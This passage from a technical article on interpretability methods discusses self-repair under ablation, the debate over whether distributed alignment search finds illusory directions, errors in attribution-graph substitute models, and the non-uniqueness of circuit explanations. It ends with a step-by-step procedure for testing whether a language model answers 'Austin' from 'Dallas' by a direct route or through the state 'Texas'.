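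Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score and $\Delta DE$ is the change in what the head directly adds to it. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

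Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction factor therefore would not correct the results of a removal experiment.

Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

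$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

If the correct word's logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore produce the repair in the previous example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Comparing two answers reduces the distortion, because both logits grow by the same factor. If Austin leads Sacramento by 4 logits, the same rescaling adds only 0.08 to the lead.

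Researchers have also found neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. When an earlier component stops writing, these neurons have less to erase, and the score recovers.

If a researcher removes the model's representation of "Texas" and the model still answers "Austin", a direct route may have carried the answer all along, or a backup may have become active only after the removal. Rescaling and reduced erasure can also preserve the answer without more information travelling from "Dallas". A removal test therefore tends to make the mediated route look less important than it is in an ordinary run.

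### Swaps that activate a dormant route

Patching a whole activation can copy other information along with the state "Texas". To isolate the state, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in the activation until swapping along it produces the predicted answers. Swapping along this direction can produce those answers even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

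In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network copies $x$ to the output through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but nothing reads it. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Now take another input $x'$ and swap along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden units become

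$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. This is the same result as swapping $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes to the output in a normal run. If $h_1$ were an unused copy of "Texas" and $h_3$ a direct link from Dallas, this swap would suggest a mediated route in a network that has only a direct one.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They tried to make the model prefer the wrong name by patching its layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little. Patching the whole MLP activation strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%, but patching only one trained direction within it weakened that preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual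 stream passed the same kind of check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects good directions. They remove the ignored part of $h_3$ in the toy network and calculate that only 20% of $h_3$'s effect remains. That figure assumes the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original experiments did, restores the whole effect. But the same is true of the suspect direction, because the output is a single number that only one direction can affect, so the toy network is too small to test the check.

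Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The trained direction in the MLP flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so one that consistently shifts the model's preference by about half is important even if it rarely flips the answer.

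The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network, comparable to computing $x$ as $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden units lets the suspect direction take the role of $h_3$. But in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Makelov and colleagues also think it implausible that MLP layers throughout a network would contain pairs of routes that exactly cancel.

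In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of a trained swap with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, a test that doesn't depend on the label. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output back. In the toy network, swapping along the best single direction moves the output about 2.08 times as far as swapping the whole activation, and swapping the rest would move it 1.08 times as far in the opposite direction.

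Swapping an activation along a trained direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for the whole activation. The usual training objective rewards larger effects regardless of what the network itself produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of swapping the input, most of the excess disappeared. The excess also appeared at sites where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly because the trained direction changed what later layers attended to.

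A swap that stays below this limit can still be wrong, because the whole activation may contain "Dallas" as well as "Texas". Gurnee and colleagues didn't train their vectors to make swaps succeed, so this kind of inflation is less of a concern for their results.

### Errors in the substitute model

The correction terms in an attribution graph come from comparing the outputs of the substitute and original MLP layers on one prompt, so the graph can show what a correction influences but not what caused it. Suppose an MLP writes "Texas" with strength 1 and the substitute reproduces 0.7 of it. The remaining 0.3 still helps produce "Austin", but the graph no longer connects it to "Dallas", so it understates the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". These remainders can be large, as they were in the graph built from J-lens vectors.

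The substitute may also reach the same output in fewer steps. Its training rewards having few active features, so a single feature could learn to respond to "Dallas" and "capital" in an early layer and write "Austin" into a later one, even if the original model computes "Texas" in between. The graph would then show a direct link that exists only in the substitute. Training would have the most opportunity to learn such a feature from frequent pairs, where one would also expect a real direct route.

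Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues tested attribution graphs, so their results give no error rate for this method on known circuits. Interventions on the original model remain the best check, and the direct link in the Dallas graph still hasn't been tested with one.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even an exact experiment may be consistent with several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass swap tests on one network, and one algorithm could match different sets of directions. The two-route network also has more than one explanation, since either route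 alone reproduces its answers, as in the $\max$ example.

Researchers usually require the map from activations to variables such as "state" to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without any restriction on this map, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm.

This could happen with the direct network. The map could translate each city's activation into a state and a position on a list of that state's cities, so that Dallas becomes (Texas, 1) and Oakland becomes (California, 1). Swapping the state would turn (Texas, 1) into (California, 1), which the map would translate back into the activation for Oakland. The network would then follow its direct link from Oakland and answer "Sacramento". It would pass the test for a mediated route, even though the information about which state each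 city is in came from the map.

Requiring a linear map rules out this trick, but it would also miss a state that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved variable finding on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear ones miss, or their maps may have performed more of the computation credited to the network.

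One reply is that several explanations can be true at once. Wu and colleagues take this view of the toy network, and it fits the two-route network, since both routes exist. The reply doesn't work for the list of cities, because the direct network has no step that computes the state.

Each group of critics suggests a remedy. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, so researchers would test more than whether a circuit reproduces the network's answers. Sutter and colleagues conclude that swap tests need an explicit assumption about how networks encode information.

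Testing on new cases also makes it harder for a map to pass by adding information the network lacks. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, which for the task with Mary and John contains names absent from the public data. For the Dallas question, a researcher could fit the map on some cities and run the swaps on others. The list has no entries for the new cities, so it would fail unless the network itself groups cities by state. A very flexible map might still learn enough geography to pass, so the map should be simple.

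### Testing a single case

The following procedure tests for a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

1. **Measure the total effect.** Run the Dallas and Oakland prompts and record the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" separately. In the earlier example, "Austin" leads by 4 in the first run and trails by 4 in the second, so the total effect is 8.

2. **Find the mediator.** Fit a simple decoder for the state on other cities. Then swap the state in a question that requires it, such as which state contains Dallas. If the answer doesn't change, the decoder has found the wrong direction. If the swap has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at the same place, its training may have exaggerated it.

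3. **Block every copy.** Run the Oakland prompt and hold the representation of the state at "Texas", as recorded in the Dallas run. Start with one copy and add others, across layers and token positions, until the result stops changing. Avoid replacing whole activations, which would also restore "Dallas".

4. **Measure what remains.** The direct effect is the gap between Austin's lead in this run and its lead of 4 in the ordinary Dallas run. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

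| Copies held at "Texas" | Austin's lead | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 8 |
| One | −1 | 5 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 1 |
| Four | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who stopped after one copy would report a direct effect of 5. The stable value is 1.

5. **Check for repair.** Compare what each later component adds to the two logits with what it added in the ordinary runs. A component that adds far more than in either run is probably reacting to the intervention. Reset it to its value from the ordinary Oakland run and measure again. If the remaining effect disappears, it came from that reaction and is not evidence of a direct route in normal use.

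6. **Reverse the test.** Keep Dallas in the prompt, set every known copy of the state to "California" and repeat the check for repair. If the model still answers "Austin", the direct route can produce the answer without the correct state. Report this result alongside the one from step 4, because the two can differ when the routes interact.

7. **Repeat with little-known towns.** Use a small Texan town and a small Californian one that the model places in the right states. Training text is unlikely to link either directly to a state capital, so little should remain once the state is fixed. If as much remains as for Dallas, the researcher has probably missed a copy of the state.
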